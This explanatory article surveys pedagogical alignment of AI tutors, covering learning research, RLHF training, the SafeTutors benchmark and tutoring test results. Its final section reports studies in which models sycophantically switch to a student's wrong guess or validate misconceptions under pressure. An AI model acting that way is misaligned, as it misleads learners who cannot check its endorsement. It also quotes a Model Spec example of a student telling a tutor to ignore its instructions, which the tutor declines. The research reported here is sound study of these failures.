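# Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models: Holding AI Tutors to Teaching Standards Beyond Factual Accuracy

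## What pedagogical alignment means

Pedagogical alignment is the effort to make a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, follow sound teaching practice as well as give correct answers. If a student asks for x in the equation 3x + 5 = 20, a general-purpose chatbot will usually do the algebra and answer that x is 5. A chatbot built to teach might instead ask what the student could do to both sides to get rid of the 5. Both replies are accurate, but the question leaves some of the algebra for the student to do.

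Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) named this aim in *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*. AI researchers already used "alignment" to mean getting a system to behave as people want, and a common shorthand for that behaviour was "honest, harmless and helpful". Sonkar and colleagues argued that helpfulness means something different in education, where a helpful tutor breaks a hard problem into manageable steps and offers hints but leaves the solving to the student. They treated pedagogical alignment as a training objective and compared ways of training for it. But a developer can pursue the same aim with written instructions alone, so it makes sense to read the term broadly, as covering any means of bringing a model's behaviour into line with good teaching.

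A pedagogically aligned tutor may give a student the answer. In the tutoring scheme Sonkar and colleagues used, the model judges the student's latest reply and then chooses an action to suit. After a wrong reply, it should promptly point out the mistake and offer a hint. If the student is still stuck after several attempts, it should give the solution. The researchers counted a tutor as misaligned if it gave the solution before any hint.

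Accuracy still matters because a student who does not know the material will have trouble noticing a false hint. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts rejected between 25% and 47% of hints from GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, depending on the topic. A later check found that 14% of hints from its successor, GPT-4, were inaccurate or wrong for the grade level.

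A tutor can get its facts right and still teach badly. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch et al., 2024) compared Google's Gemini 1.0, given a tutoring prompt, with LearnLM-Tutor, a version of the same model with extra training in how to tutor. Raters could fully verify 96% of the prompted model's factual replies and 93% of LearnLM-Tutor's, a difference that could be due to chance. Teachers still preferred LearnLM-Tutor on most of the teaching qualities the team measured. Their preference must have come from something other than factual accuracy, though it doesn't prove that students would have learned more from LearnLM-Tutor.

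### Ideas from research on learning

Much of the vocabulary of pedagogical alignment is older than chatbots. In 1976 the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor helped children aged three to five build a three-dimensional structure that was too hard for them alone. They called this help scaffolding. The tutor handles the parts of a task that are beyond the child, so that the child can concentrate on the parts within reach, and withdraws the support as the child improves. In *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, the education writer Carl Hendrick lists the tutor's jobs in this early work: winning the child's interest, simplifying the task, keeping the child on it, pointing out the features that matter, limiting frustration and demonstrating. About half of these jobs concern motivation. Educators later linked scaffolding to the "zone of proximal development",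 the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can manage with support but not yet alone.

Experienced human tutors often begin with an indirect cue, as slight as "what else?", and let students find their own mistakes, according to the studies that Vanacore and colleagues review. When a student gets stuck, the tutors become more direct and may explain or demonstrate a step. Explanations help more when students then restate them in their own words.

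The hard part is deciding how much help to give and when. In 1978 Wood and two colleagues tested a simple rule: more help after a failure, less after a success. Children whose tutor followed the rule did far better than the rest, but the experiment had only 32 children, eight for each style of teaching. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated it with 285 three-year-olds and found no benefit. Their tutors followed the instructions about as well as the original ones had (68.9% of the time, against 70%), so sloppy tutoring probably doesn't explain the different result. Hendrick concludes that the rule was too mechanical, and that fitting support to the learner remains a good idea. That seems right, and results from three-year-olds using a construction toy are weak evidence about teenagers learning algebra. Still, a developer would be tempted to write a rule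 like "give more help after each wrong answer" into a chatbot's instructions.

Feedback has a much larger evidence base. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) pooled 435 studies and distinguished between telling learners what the goal is, how far they have come, and where to go next. On average, feedback raised results by 0.48 standard deviations (the usual unit for the spread of scores), but the effect varied widely by type. It was 0.24 for rewards and punishments, 0.46 for corrective feedback, which tells learners whether they were right and what the answer was, and 0.99 for what the researchers call high-information feedback. High-information feedback also helps learners monitor how they are working, and at its best it explains why a mistake happened and how to avoid it next time.

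The 0.99 figure calls for caution because it rests on 42 of the 994 effects in the analysis, and the results varied widely from study to study. The analysis also had too little data to test "where to go next" separately, so 0.99 is not an estimate of the value of a good hint. The comparison does support ranking a reply that tells the student what went wrong and what to try some way above "wrong, the answer is 5".

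Students do not always want the more informative reply. Psychologists once treated a child's requests for help as a sign of dependence or even incompetence. *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning* (Nelson-Le Gall, 1985) recast asking for help as a skill that learners need. Nelson-Le Gall had earlier distinguished executive help-seeking, in which the learner wants the task finished and asks for the answer, from instrumental help-seeking, in which the learner asks for just enough help, such as a hint or an explanation, to finish the task alone. "Help me with question 4" could be either, and a chatbot that takes every request at face value will serve executive help-seeking well.

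Performance during practice is a poor guide to learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as what can be observed during practice or just after it, and learning as the relatively permanent change that lets people remember something later and apply it in new situations (transfer). The two can move in opposite directions. In one experiment the paper reviews, participants practised finding the volumes of four differently shaped solids, either one shape at a time or in a mixed order. The group that practised one shape at a time solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group did better a week later.

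In one experiment, children who practised throwing beanbags at a target from two and four feet away were later more accurate from three feet than children who had practised only from three feet. Learners often mistake smooth practice for successful learning. Most of these experiments varied the timing or variety of practice, and none used an AI tutor. Still, it is fairly safe to infer that a student using a chatbot can get every exercise right, feel good about it, and be no better prepared for the exam.

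### From hand-written rules to a single prompt

Jurenka and colleagues see much the same design in Sidney Pressey's mechanical teaching machine of 1924, B. F. Skinner's of 1954, and the software that followed. The learner works alone through a fixed set of materials, and the system gives feedback and adjusts to the learner's progress, for example by choosing a harder or easier problem.

In the 1970s and 1980s, the dominant approach in AI was the expert system, a program that reasons from rules written by specialists. Builders of intelligent tutoring systems adopted this approach. Sokolnicki (1991), in *Towards knowledge-based tutors*, described these tutors as "an important by-product of knowledge-based expert systems". They typically had two loops. The inner loop checked each step of the student's work on a problem, flagged errors and offered increasingly specific hints. The outer loop chose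 the next problem.

To run those loops, the software needed some model of the student's thinking. Early designers wrote production rules, if-then statements meant to mirror the mental steps of someone solving the problem, such as "if a number has been added to the unknown, subtract it from both sides." Others added knowledge tracing, which estimates the probability that the student has mastered a particular skill and updates that estimate as the student practises. A few systems could also converse with students in ordinary language. The best known of these, AutoTutor, was expensive to write material for and had a limited conversational range.

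An advantage of hand-written rules was that somebody had decided how the tutor should teach, and anyone could inspect the decision. Students still sought answers, though. Designers had rationed the help with some care, but the last hint in a sequence usually told students exactly what to enter, and some clicked straight through to it without reading the others, a form of executive help-seeking. LearnLab's *Help abuse* cites a 2006 study in which Vincent Aleven and colleagues counted abuse of the hints on 36% of students' actions in one unit of a geometry tutor, or 14% if a burst of rapid clicks counts as one action. Jurenka and colleagues judge the evidence that such systems improved learning to be mixed.

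Large language models removed most of the work of building a tutor. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that developers of older systems wrote all the teaching methods, subject knowledge and feedback by hand. Now a single prompt produces a fluent conversational tutor. Khanmigo, a tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy, and similar systems already reach millions of students.

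The labour is gone, but the old decisions about teaching remain in the model, where they are much harder to see. Unless a developer intervenes, the tutor uses whatever teaching methods the model picked up in training, and Vanacore and colleagues find that these defaults often conflict with what research on tutoring recommends. They also find that language models struggle to work out what a student knows, which was the job of knowledge tracing, and they favour combining the two. So far that is uncommon. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of language-model tutors and found an explicit estimate of the student's knowledge or state in only 20.

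### How a chat model is made

A chat model's default habits come from how developers build it. They begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. In the process it picks up facts, languages and writing styles. Nothing in this stage favours teaching students over simply telling them the answer, and good examples of teaching are scarce. Jurenka and colleagues knew of only four openly available datasets of human tutoring, all with serious limitations.

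The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example conversations that show the behaviour they want and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it imitates them. The examples for an ordinary assistant show questions and good answers, while those for a tutor might show a student's mistake and a well-chosen hint. Teachers wrote a small set of conversations to fine-tune LearnLM-Tutor in this way. However, SFT only shows the model good replies and doesn't teach it that one passable reply is better than another.

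Preference learning fills that gap. Its training data consist of pairs of replies to the same message, with the better reply marked. In the algebra example, a pair might contain "x is 5" and the question about both sides of the equation, and a teacher and an impatient student could easily disagree about which is better. Some methods adjust the model directly from such pairs. Others use the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores any reply.

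In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that scores well. When the scores derive from people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and those preferences determine what "helpful" means in practice. If the people who compare replies like complete answers, the model learns to supply them. Jurenka and colleagues warn that this definition of helpfulness may often be at odds with students' learning. The same method would reward good teaching just as readily if replies could be scored for it.

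After training, a developer or teacher can still steer the model with a system instruction, which is text the model receives before the conversation starts. One prompt for AI tutors includes the line "Only ask one question at a time." Such an instruction takes almost no effort to add and changes none of the model's internal numbers, which helps explain why 25 of the 33 papers at a 2023 workshop on generative AI in education relied on prompting. But what the model learned earlier can weaken the instruction's effect. Jurenka and colleagues found that prompts alone produced unreliable teaching, though they noted that each new generation of models was easier to steer this way.

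### From a teaching standard to a student's learning

All of these methods require someone to first choose a specific standard for good teaching, such as that students should do most of the thinking. Educational researchers have not agreed on a list of standards, and one synthesis that Jurenka and colleagues mention drew thirty separate principles of instruction from only nine sources. The standard then has to become a criterion that a reader can check against a transcript, such as whether the tutor revealed the answer before the student had tried. Developers use training or a system instruction to push the model towards the criterion. Human raters, or a second language model acting as judge, then measure how closely the tutor meets it, sometimes in conversations with a student simulated by another language model. The last step is to find out whether real students learn more, ideally with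 a test that they take later and without the tutor.

Success at one point in this chain does not guarantee success at the next. A judge that applied only the criterion about answers would give full marks to a tutor that never said anything useful. There is also less evidence about the end of the chain, which matters most. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, while 34 reported any later outcome for the learner or the task. Only nine combined such an outcome with an explicit teaching policy and an estimate of the student's state that the tutor acted on.

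## How a correct response can be poor teaching

A student working on the equation 3x + 5 = 20 asks a tutor, "Is x = 2?" The tutor says no and writes out the solution: 3x = 15, so x = 5. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) calls this reply "correct, clear, and pedagogically harmful".

The student has missed a chance to check the answer. Putting 2 in place of x gives 3 × 2 + 5 = 11, not 20, so the student could have quickly seen that 2 is wrong, but now has only the tutor's word for it. The same check works on any equation, including one in an exam.

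Nobody has found out why the student answered 2, either. It may have been a guess, or the student may have added 3x and 5 to get 8x, written 8x = 20, and noticed that 8 goes into 20 twice with 4 left over. A student who believes that 3x + 5 equals 8x can copy the tutor's derivation, agree with every line, and still make the same mistake in the next question.

The student has also lost some practice at recall. Solving the equation means remembering what to do with the 5 and why it has to happen on both sides, and the derivation supplies both. In *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students*, a randomised trial, students who used ChatGPT scored higher on an immediate quiz than students who used their school's own materials, but the groups did no differently on a later retention test. The researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that looking things up may have replaced the recall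 that makes knowledge last.

A better reply would be: "You can check that yourself. Put 2 in place of x on the left-hand side. What do you get?" Once the student has found 11, the tutor can ask where the 2 came from. A student who guessed needs help with a first step, while one who combined 3x + 5 into 8x needs to see that the two expressions are different (when x is 2, the first is 11 and the second is 16). This takes longer, and a student who has already tried several times may do better with the full derivation.

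### How true content fails a learner

The derivation gave the student too much too soon. The same thing happens when a student asks how to start a proof and gets the finished proof. People learn a method largely by doing the reasoning it requires, and a complete solution leaves them none to do.

In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) found that many of GPT-5's replies to students' maths solutions gave away the whole solution, although about 96% were factually correct (with GPT-5 itself as the grader). Ten annotators then compared GPT-5's replies with those of a much smaller model that the researchers had trained to tutor. The small model was factually correct only 70% of the time, but annotators preferred its reply in 54% of comparisons. When they rejected GPT-5's reply, it was most often because it revealed the final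 answer and did less to support the student's own reasoning. With about 35 comparisons, 54% is close to chance, and the annotators were language-technology students and professors, not schoolteachers. Still, it is striking that the small model did about as well as GPT-5 despite making many more factual errors.

A tutor can also judge an answer correctly and miss the misconception behind it. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) gives the example of a student who solves (−8) − (−5) by reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that, since there are negatives, the answer must be −3. The answer is correct, so "Well done!" is an accurate reply. But the student's rule is false, and praise gives the student no reason to doubt it. Unlike a careless slip, a misconception produces the same error repeatedly, though with some numbers it still leads to the right answer.

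Cases like this are rare and hard to catch. In 20,964 real answers from the maths platform Eedi, Imran and Bulathwela found 343 that were correct but rested on flawed reasoning, and 71% of those came from just two questions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% of the cases they tested it on. But at the rate such cases occur naturally, it would raise about four false alarms for each real one, so a tutor that acted on every alarm would mostly be correcting students who had understood. It is simpler to ask a follow-up question such as (−5) − (−8), for which the student's rule also gives −3, while the right answer is 3.

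A model may notice that a student's answer is wrong without knowing what caused the mistake. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mistral-7B was the best of the five at spotting mistakes in a mixture of right and wrong answers, but it was the worst at diagnosing them, picking the right misconception from a list of 55 at most about a quarter of the time. Giving the tutors a diagnosis didn't help much, and their students did about as well when the diagnosis was deliberately wrong. But the students were simulated by another language model, and a model that already knows algebra may recover from almost any tutoring.

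The obvious remedy is to ask the student, but models seldom do this well. In *SIT-Eval*, Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026) scored eight models turn by turn and found that all of them struggled most with clearing up ambiguous messages and with Socratic questioning, in which the tutor leads the student by asking questions. *PEBBLE*, another test with simulated students, found eight models weak at asking diagnostic questions and repairing misconceptions, but close to perfect at emotional support.

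An explanation can be true but pitched at the wrong level. Telling a twelve-year-old to "apply the additive inverse to isolate the linear term" is accurate, but "subtract 5" is easier to follow. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, and each unfamiliar term uses some of that capacity. Guidance that a beginner needs can also get in the way of a stronger student, who has to read through steps they could have skipped. Psychologists call this expertise reversal.

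Length makes this worse. At a workshop that Jurenka and colleagues ran with 34 British educators, mostly secondary-school teachers, some complained of "wall-of-text" replies that ignored the learner's level. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared explanations written by language models with brief ones written by experts. The models' explanations were longer, and the language models judging them rated them highly, but learners who read them did no better than learners who worked alone. The experts' explanations helped the learners who had started out stronger. These results come from exploratory subgroup comparisons and may not hold up, but the researchers' explanation is plausible: the judges had not lowered their ratings of the long explanations for complexity.

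Sometimes a correct response doesn't fit what the course is teaching. If a class is learning to solve quadratic equations by completing the square and the tutor solves one with the quadratic formula, the roots are right, but the student hasn't practised the method being taught and may now have two sets of notation to reconcile. Hazra and colleagues connect this failure to constructive alignment, the principle that a course's goals, activities and tests should fit together. In one of their chemistry items, a student asks for the steps in making PVC without the explanations. An accurate list of steps would answer the request without teaching the chemistry behind them.

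A general-purpose model lacks information about what a particular class is doing unless someone provides it. Students and teachers at Jurenka and colleagues' workshops complained that both human and AI tutors didn't know the details of their syllabus or exam board. One way to address this is to connect the tutor to the course. For ShiffBot, an experimental assistant for students of the programming teacher Daniel Shiffman, the developers linked the model to his video lectures so that it could draw on the relevant passage and send students there. They also put it inside the code editor he uses in class.

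Even an accurate "Yes, that's right" may do harm. Judging one's own work is a skill, and students who are told immediately every time whether they are right don't practise it. They may also stop doubting the tutor. In the experiment reported in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with free use of ChatGPT became more confident but also accepted a substantial amount of incorrect advice. Students prompted to reflect accepted less of it. A tutor might similarly ask "How could you check?" before saying whether an answer is right.

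A good explanation can also do harm by making students feel they have understood when they may not have. A tutor explains why the 5 has to go first, the student says "got it", and neither finds out whether the student could do it alone. People take the ease of following an explanation as a sign that they know the material, which the review *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* calls the "pitfall of fluency". *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) warns that even good explanations carry this risk and that learners should not be left alone with one.

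Students misjudged their own learning long before chatbots. According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, students think they learn more from a lecturer who stands upright and makes eye contact, even when they don't. *Learners misperceive the benefits of redundant text in multimedia learning* describes learners who didn't notice that redundant text was hampering their understanding. In the small study *Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education*, students likewise felt more confident with the chatbot but did not score significantly better.

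Some students may be less likely to mistake a smooth explanation for learning. Earlier research had found that undergraduates felt they learned less in active classes, where students work on problems instead of listening, than in lectures. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that students who already have a degree may be better judges of their own learning. If so, smooth explanations are most likely to mislead younger students, who are also the most likely to need a tutor. A tutor can easily guard against this by setting another equation, such as 4x + 7 = 31, and offering no help unless the student asks.

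### The SafeTutors results

In March 2026, Hazra and colleagues released a benchmark (a fixed set of test items for comparing models) built around failures like these. It covers mathematics, physics and chemistry, and divides the ways a tutor can harm learning into 11 dimensions and 48 sub-risks. It has 3,135 single-turn items, in which the tutor answers one student message, and 2,820 multi-turn items, which are conversations of five to eight turns. Three language models judged the replies of 11 models by majority vote, and two doctoral students with teaching experience labelled a sample as a check. The researchers report substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

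The table lists each dimension with a typical failing. The last two columns show how often the judges found harm in the mathematics replies of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025 and the newest of the 11 models.

| Dimension | Sub-risks | A typical failing | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 4 | Supplies the full solution | 50% | 92% |
| Epistemic | 5 | States a rule without explaining where it comes from | 36% | 31% |
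| Metacognitive | 4 | Judges the answer before the student can | 66% | 96% |
| Motivational–affective | 5 | Takes the challenge out of the task | 34% | 94% |
| Developmental and equity | 5 | Uses terms beyond the student's level | 20% | 80% |
| Instructional alignment | 5 | Pursues a goal that isn't the lesson's | 21% | 80% |
| Behavioural and inquiry | 4 | Does work set for the student | 50% | 90% |
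| Ethical–epistemic integrity | 4 | Writes something the student could hand in | 21% | 87% |
| Informational–semantic | 4 | Gives a false or misleading explanation | 12% | 6% |
| Reflective–critical | 5 | Offers one method and no comparison | 47% | 92% |
| Pedagogical relationship | 3 | Leaves the student no say in what comes next | 14% | 88% |

GPT-5-mini did well on the informational dimension, which comes closest to ordinary accuracy. In physics, the judges found no informational harm in any of the conversations that tested for it, but they found cognitive harm in 82% of those that tested for cognitive harm. The other models' single-turn replies showed a similar split. They scored from 3.3 to 4.7 out of 5 for clarity, but no model scored above 0.21 out of 5 for how much of the reasoning it left to the learner.

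Bigger models were not reliably better. Hazra and colleagues compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Across 33 combinations of subject and dimension in the single-turn test, the larger model's harm rate was lower in 17, higher in 14 and equal in two.

The paper's most dramatic figure is a rise in "pedagogical failures" from 17.7% in single-turn items to 77.8% in multi-turn ones. These percentages are averages for only one of the 11 dimensions, pedagogical relationship, which covers over-trust in the AI, loss of the learner's agency, and emotional attachment. Averaged over all 11 dimensions, harm rose by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject.

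Much of the rise to 77.8% could come from the way the judges counted. They marked a whole conversation as harmful if the tutor failed at any point in it, so longer conversations offered more chances to fail. If a tutor had a constant 17.7% chance of failing on each turn, and its failures were independent, it would fail at least once in 62% of five-turn conversations and 79% of eight-turn ones. Real failures probably cluster, which would lower those numbers, but the reported jump is still weak evidence that models deteriorate over a conversation.

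The longer conversations also put more pressure on the tutor to give in, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure. The student's messages are fixed in advance, so even if a tutor asked an excellent question on the second turn, the student would ignore it and carry on with the script. This makes it very hard to interpret the paper's finding that students showed signs of learning in only about 5% to 13% of conversations.

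Changes in the judges' instructions also make the comparison harder to interpret. Informational harm fell from 60.5% in single-turn items to 11.9% in multi-turn ones, which Hazra and colleagues attribute to the extra context in a conversation. But under the single-turn instructions, judges had to mark a reply as harmful if it gave the final answer without guidance or failed to ask a diagnostic question, whichever dimension they were scoring. A reply could therefore count as informationally harmful without containing a false statement.

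These figures don't measure how often bad teaching occurs in everyday use, because Hazra and colleagues wrote the items to provoke it and used a language model to filter out any that didn't. Some of the definitions are also very strict. For example, a tutor meets the definition of a reflective–critical harm if it shows a student one way to solve 3x + 5 = 20 without inviting a comparison with another. Many good teachers would do the same when busy. The test included no human tutors, so it can't show how they would have scored.

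### Results on newer models

The other ten models tested were open-weight systems from 2023 and 2024: Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, Meta's Llama 3 (8B) and Llama 3.1 (70B), Mistral-7B and Mixtral from the French company Mistral, Yi-34B from the Chinese company 01.AI, and four sizes of Qwen2.5. All are far behind the leading models of late 2026, which seem to have no public SafeTutors scores. Evidence about those newer models has to come from other tests, which use different items and graders.

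Two 2026 papers suggest that newer models make fewer gross errors but still tend to leave the student with too little to do. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) used an automatic grader to score four models, including ChatGPT 5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tutoring conversations. The models identified the student's mistake between 91.5% and 100% of the time but gave the student a concrete next step only 46.5% to 63.5% of the time, which was each model's lowest score. In *TACT* (2026), a test of English-language tutoring whose five criteria include fitting the learner's level and not leaking the answer, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.81 out of 1 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.77.

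A model's price also seems to matter. *FairTutor* (2026) ran 50 tutoring queries through a low-cost model and a premium one. The low-cost model gave the answer away in seven and offered weak scaffolding in 18. The premium model averaged 4.87 out of 5, although it too sometimes gave away answers. The low-cost model's 14% rate of giving away answers is about the same as that of the most restrained open-weight models on single-turn items in SafeTutors (14% to 16%). The same open-weight models often received harm rates of 60% or more, which suggests that Hazra and colleagues' broad definition of harm accounts for much of those rates. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI and human tutoring produced equal gains on the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that current models fail as tutors three times out of four.

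## Where teaching norms part from general helpfulness

A chatbot that writes out the whole solution for a student is usually doing what its training rewarded. In preference learning, raters can immediately judge whether a reply is clear, complete and correct, but not whether a student who read it could solve the next equation alone. Many raters will see a guiding question as less complete than a full solution.

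Vassar, Renzella and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Towards Pedagogical LLMs with Supervised Fine Tuning for Computing Education* that commercial models aligned to be helpful assistants "may oppose key tenets of education". They meant constructivism, the theory that learners build knowledge by doing things more than by listening. They used six tests to filter 2,500 answers that paid tutors had written on programming course forums, and one test was that an answer should offer suggestions instead of solutions. Only 528 answers passed all six. The other tests covered matters such as tone, so it isn't clear how many tutors had given the solution.

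### Approval now, performance later

It helps to write the two aims down. Call the student's message x and the reply y. An ordinary assistant's objective is the average approval that its replies would earn:

assistant's objective = E[ r(x, y) ]

Here r is a score that predicts how much a rater would like the reply, and E means the average over many messages and replies. A tutor's objective depends on something that happens later:

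tutor's objective = E[ L(x, y) ]

L is how well the student does afterwards on a new problem, without the tutor.

Take 3x + 5 = 20 again, with two possible replies. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Reply | Raters who prefer it | Students who can solve a new equation alone a week later |
|---|---|---|
| "x is 5", with the working | 80% | 40% |
| "What could you do to both sides to get rid of the 5?" | 20% | 60% |

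The assistant's objective ranks the full solution first, and the tutor's objective ranks it second.

Training can turn this disagreement into a habit. The Bradley–Terry model, a common way to convert comparisons into scores, sets the gap between two replies' scores equal to the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. The odds here are 4 to 1, so the gap is about 1.39. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses an idealised account of training in which the model multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the reply's score and β measures how hard the training pushes.

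If the model initially gives the two replies equally often, half of its students can solve the new equation. After training with β = 1, it gives the full solution 80% of the time, and the share of students who succeed falls to 44%. With β = 2, it gives the full solution 94% of the time and 41% succeed. Students do worse even though all the raters were honest and the training worked as designed.

The two objectives sometimes agree. For example, both can favour the full solution once a student has tried several times. Scores might also be much closer to L if developers asked experienced teachers which reply would teach more. So the disagreement comes more from whom developers ask, and what they ask, than from preference learning itself.

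Training on L directly is hard because the test comes days later and it is unclear which of the tutor's many replies deserves the credit. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same problem in assistants that advise on relationships and other personal decisions. They argue that when the outcome that matters is delayed and noisy, training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. They consider immediate approval a reasonable target for tasks such as coding and summarising. Their paper does not cover tutoring, but tutoring has the same delay.

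### What a teacher has to weigh

A general assistant mostly has to satisfy the person typing, but a tutor also has to consider the teacher who set the exercise, the school that will certify the result and, for a child, the parents. These people may want different things. For example, a parent may want the homework finished by bedtime, while the teacher wants to find out which questions the class couldn't do, and perfect answers would hide that.

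The Model Spec, OpenAI's main statement of how its models should behave, deals with such conflicts by ranking instructions. The October 2025 version places a developer's instructions above a user's (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a developer sets up a maths tutor for a 14- or 15-year-old and tells it to give hints, not solutions. The student then tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve a problem about the dimensions of a garden. The model should suggest working through the problem together and ask how to turn the description into an equation. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented OpenAI's first version in 2024, already used this tutor as an example.

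The result in the example is good for teaching only because the developer wanted hints. The same ranking would support a developer whose homework app always gave the full solution. If the student pasted the same problem into ordinary ChatGPT, the teacher would have no say in the conversation.

Teachers also work to a longer timescale. An assistant can treat a task as finished when the user is satisfied, whereas a teacher may accept a frustrating lesson if it helps students on next month's exam. The mixed practice described earlier, in which students did worse at first but better a week later, would score poorly on a satisfaction survey.

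Teaching differs most plainly from general assistance in that students need to do some of the work themselves. But not all effort is valuable. A student who is learning to interpret graphs gains little from struggling with plotting software for an hour, so a good tutor might draw the graph. In a course on handling data, however, using the software could be what the student is meant to learn. The tutor has to know which part of the task the teacher wanted the student to practise.

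A tutor also has to be franker about problems the student didn't raise. Someone who asks an assistant to tidy up a paragraph may not care that the argument is weak, but a teacher ought to mention it. But a teacher can hold back a correction for a minute so the student can find the mistake, which would probably irritate an ordinary user.

Writing a report for someone else is normal work for an assistant. In a course, whether it is cheating depends on the rules for that assignment, which the model usually hasn't seen. Cheating is also a separate problem from failing to learn. A student might copy a solution with the teacher's permission and learn nothing. Another might learn a lot from a good hint during a take-home exam and still have broken the rules. A tutor that is good at giving hints can therefore still help students cheat.

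### Agreeing with the student

Teaching norms and general helpfulness conflict most sharply over sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Sycophancy makes any assistant an unreliable adviser, but it is worse in a tutor, because students bring mistakes to the tutor and often can't tell when it has endorsed one.

*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) measured how a student's guess changes a model's answer. The study gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects. The control prompt contained only the question. In the other prompts, the student asked "Is it…?" about the right answer or a wrong one, or wavered between two options, either one right and one wrong or both wrong. The models had to reply with a single letter.

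When the student offered no guess, accuracy ranged from 68% for the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, to 84% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose by as much as 14.7 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by as much as 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones. The gap between the best and worst conditions was about 30 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 8 for GPT-4o. The student's guesses affected GPT-4.1's accuracy more than GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4.1 was the newer and generally more capable of the two large models.

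Most of the changed answers switched to the student's suggestion. GPT-4.1 switched to an option the student had mentioned on 6.2% of questions, and to some other option on only 1.7%. For GPT-4.1-nano, the figures were 18.8% and 2.8%. On one question, GPT-4.1-nano initially gave the correct option, B, a probability of 63.7%. When the student asked about C, the probability of C rose from 20.7% to 98.9%.

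Arvin points out that this could widen the gap between students, because those who already have the right idea get a more accurate tutor and those who have the wrong idea get a less accurate one.

The models' behaviour is partly defensible, because a student's guess is some evidence about the right answer and a model that is unsure might reasonably lean towards it. But a student who asks "Is it C?" wants an independent check, which a tutor that leans towards C can't provide. A more serious limitation is that the models had to answer with one letter and had no room for working, which may have made them easier to sway. The models are also old, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from ChatGPT in February 2026 (*Model Release Notes*).

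*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, May 2026) tests newer models in actual tutoring conversations. The test starts from 360 common misconceptions in six subjects, from mathematics to economics. In each conversation the student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student presses the tutor to agree, and the tutor replies again. Judges score only this last reply. The student presses in one of three ways and at one of three levels of confidence, which makes nine versions of each conversation.

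A student may defend a wrong answer with advanced ideas that don't belong in the lesson. For instance, a student who expands (a + b)² as a² + b² could point out that this is correct in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. This is true but doesn't help in a school algebra class. Other students say that their notes or their teacher support them, or plead with the tutor not to tell them they are wrong.

Kasneci and Kasneci ran the 2,268 conversations in the test set on two models from the second half of 2025. Both models validated or blurred the misconception in about 14% of their final replies, but they did so under different kinds of pressure.

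| How the student pressed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced ideas from outside the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea to be spared a correction | 18.1% | 8.9% |

A single average would have hidden each model's strengths and weaknesses. GPT-5.2 was good at spotting sophisticated but irrelevant ideas, but comparatively poor at giving students answers that would disappoint them. Its performance varied little with how confidently the student spoke. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most trouble when *hesitant* students raised advanced ideas, and it gave way in 27% of those conversations.

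The 14% figure is less reliable than it looks. The same two models served as judges, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies as sycophantic, while Claude flagged 14.1% of them. Kasneci and Kasneci settled the 530 disagreements themselves and judged 520 of the replies sycophantic. They were arguing that sycophancy is a danger, so independent readers would have been more convincing. But they also found sycophancy in 10 of the 98 replies they checked that both judges had passed. If that rate held for every reply both judges passed, the total would be nearer 23% than 14%. Because nobody scored the tutor's first reply, the results don't show how often a tutor corrected the mistake and then backed down.

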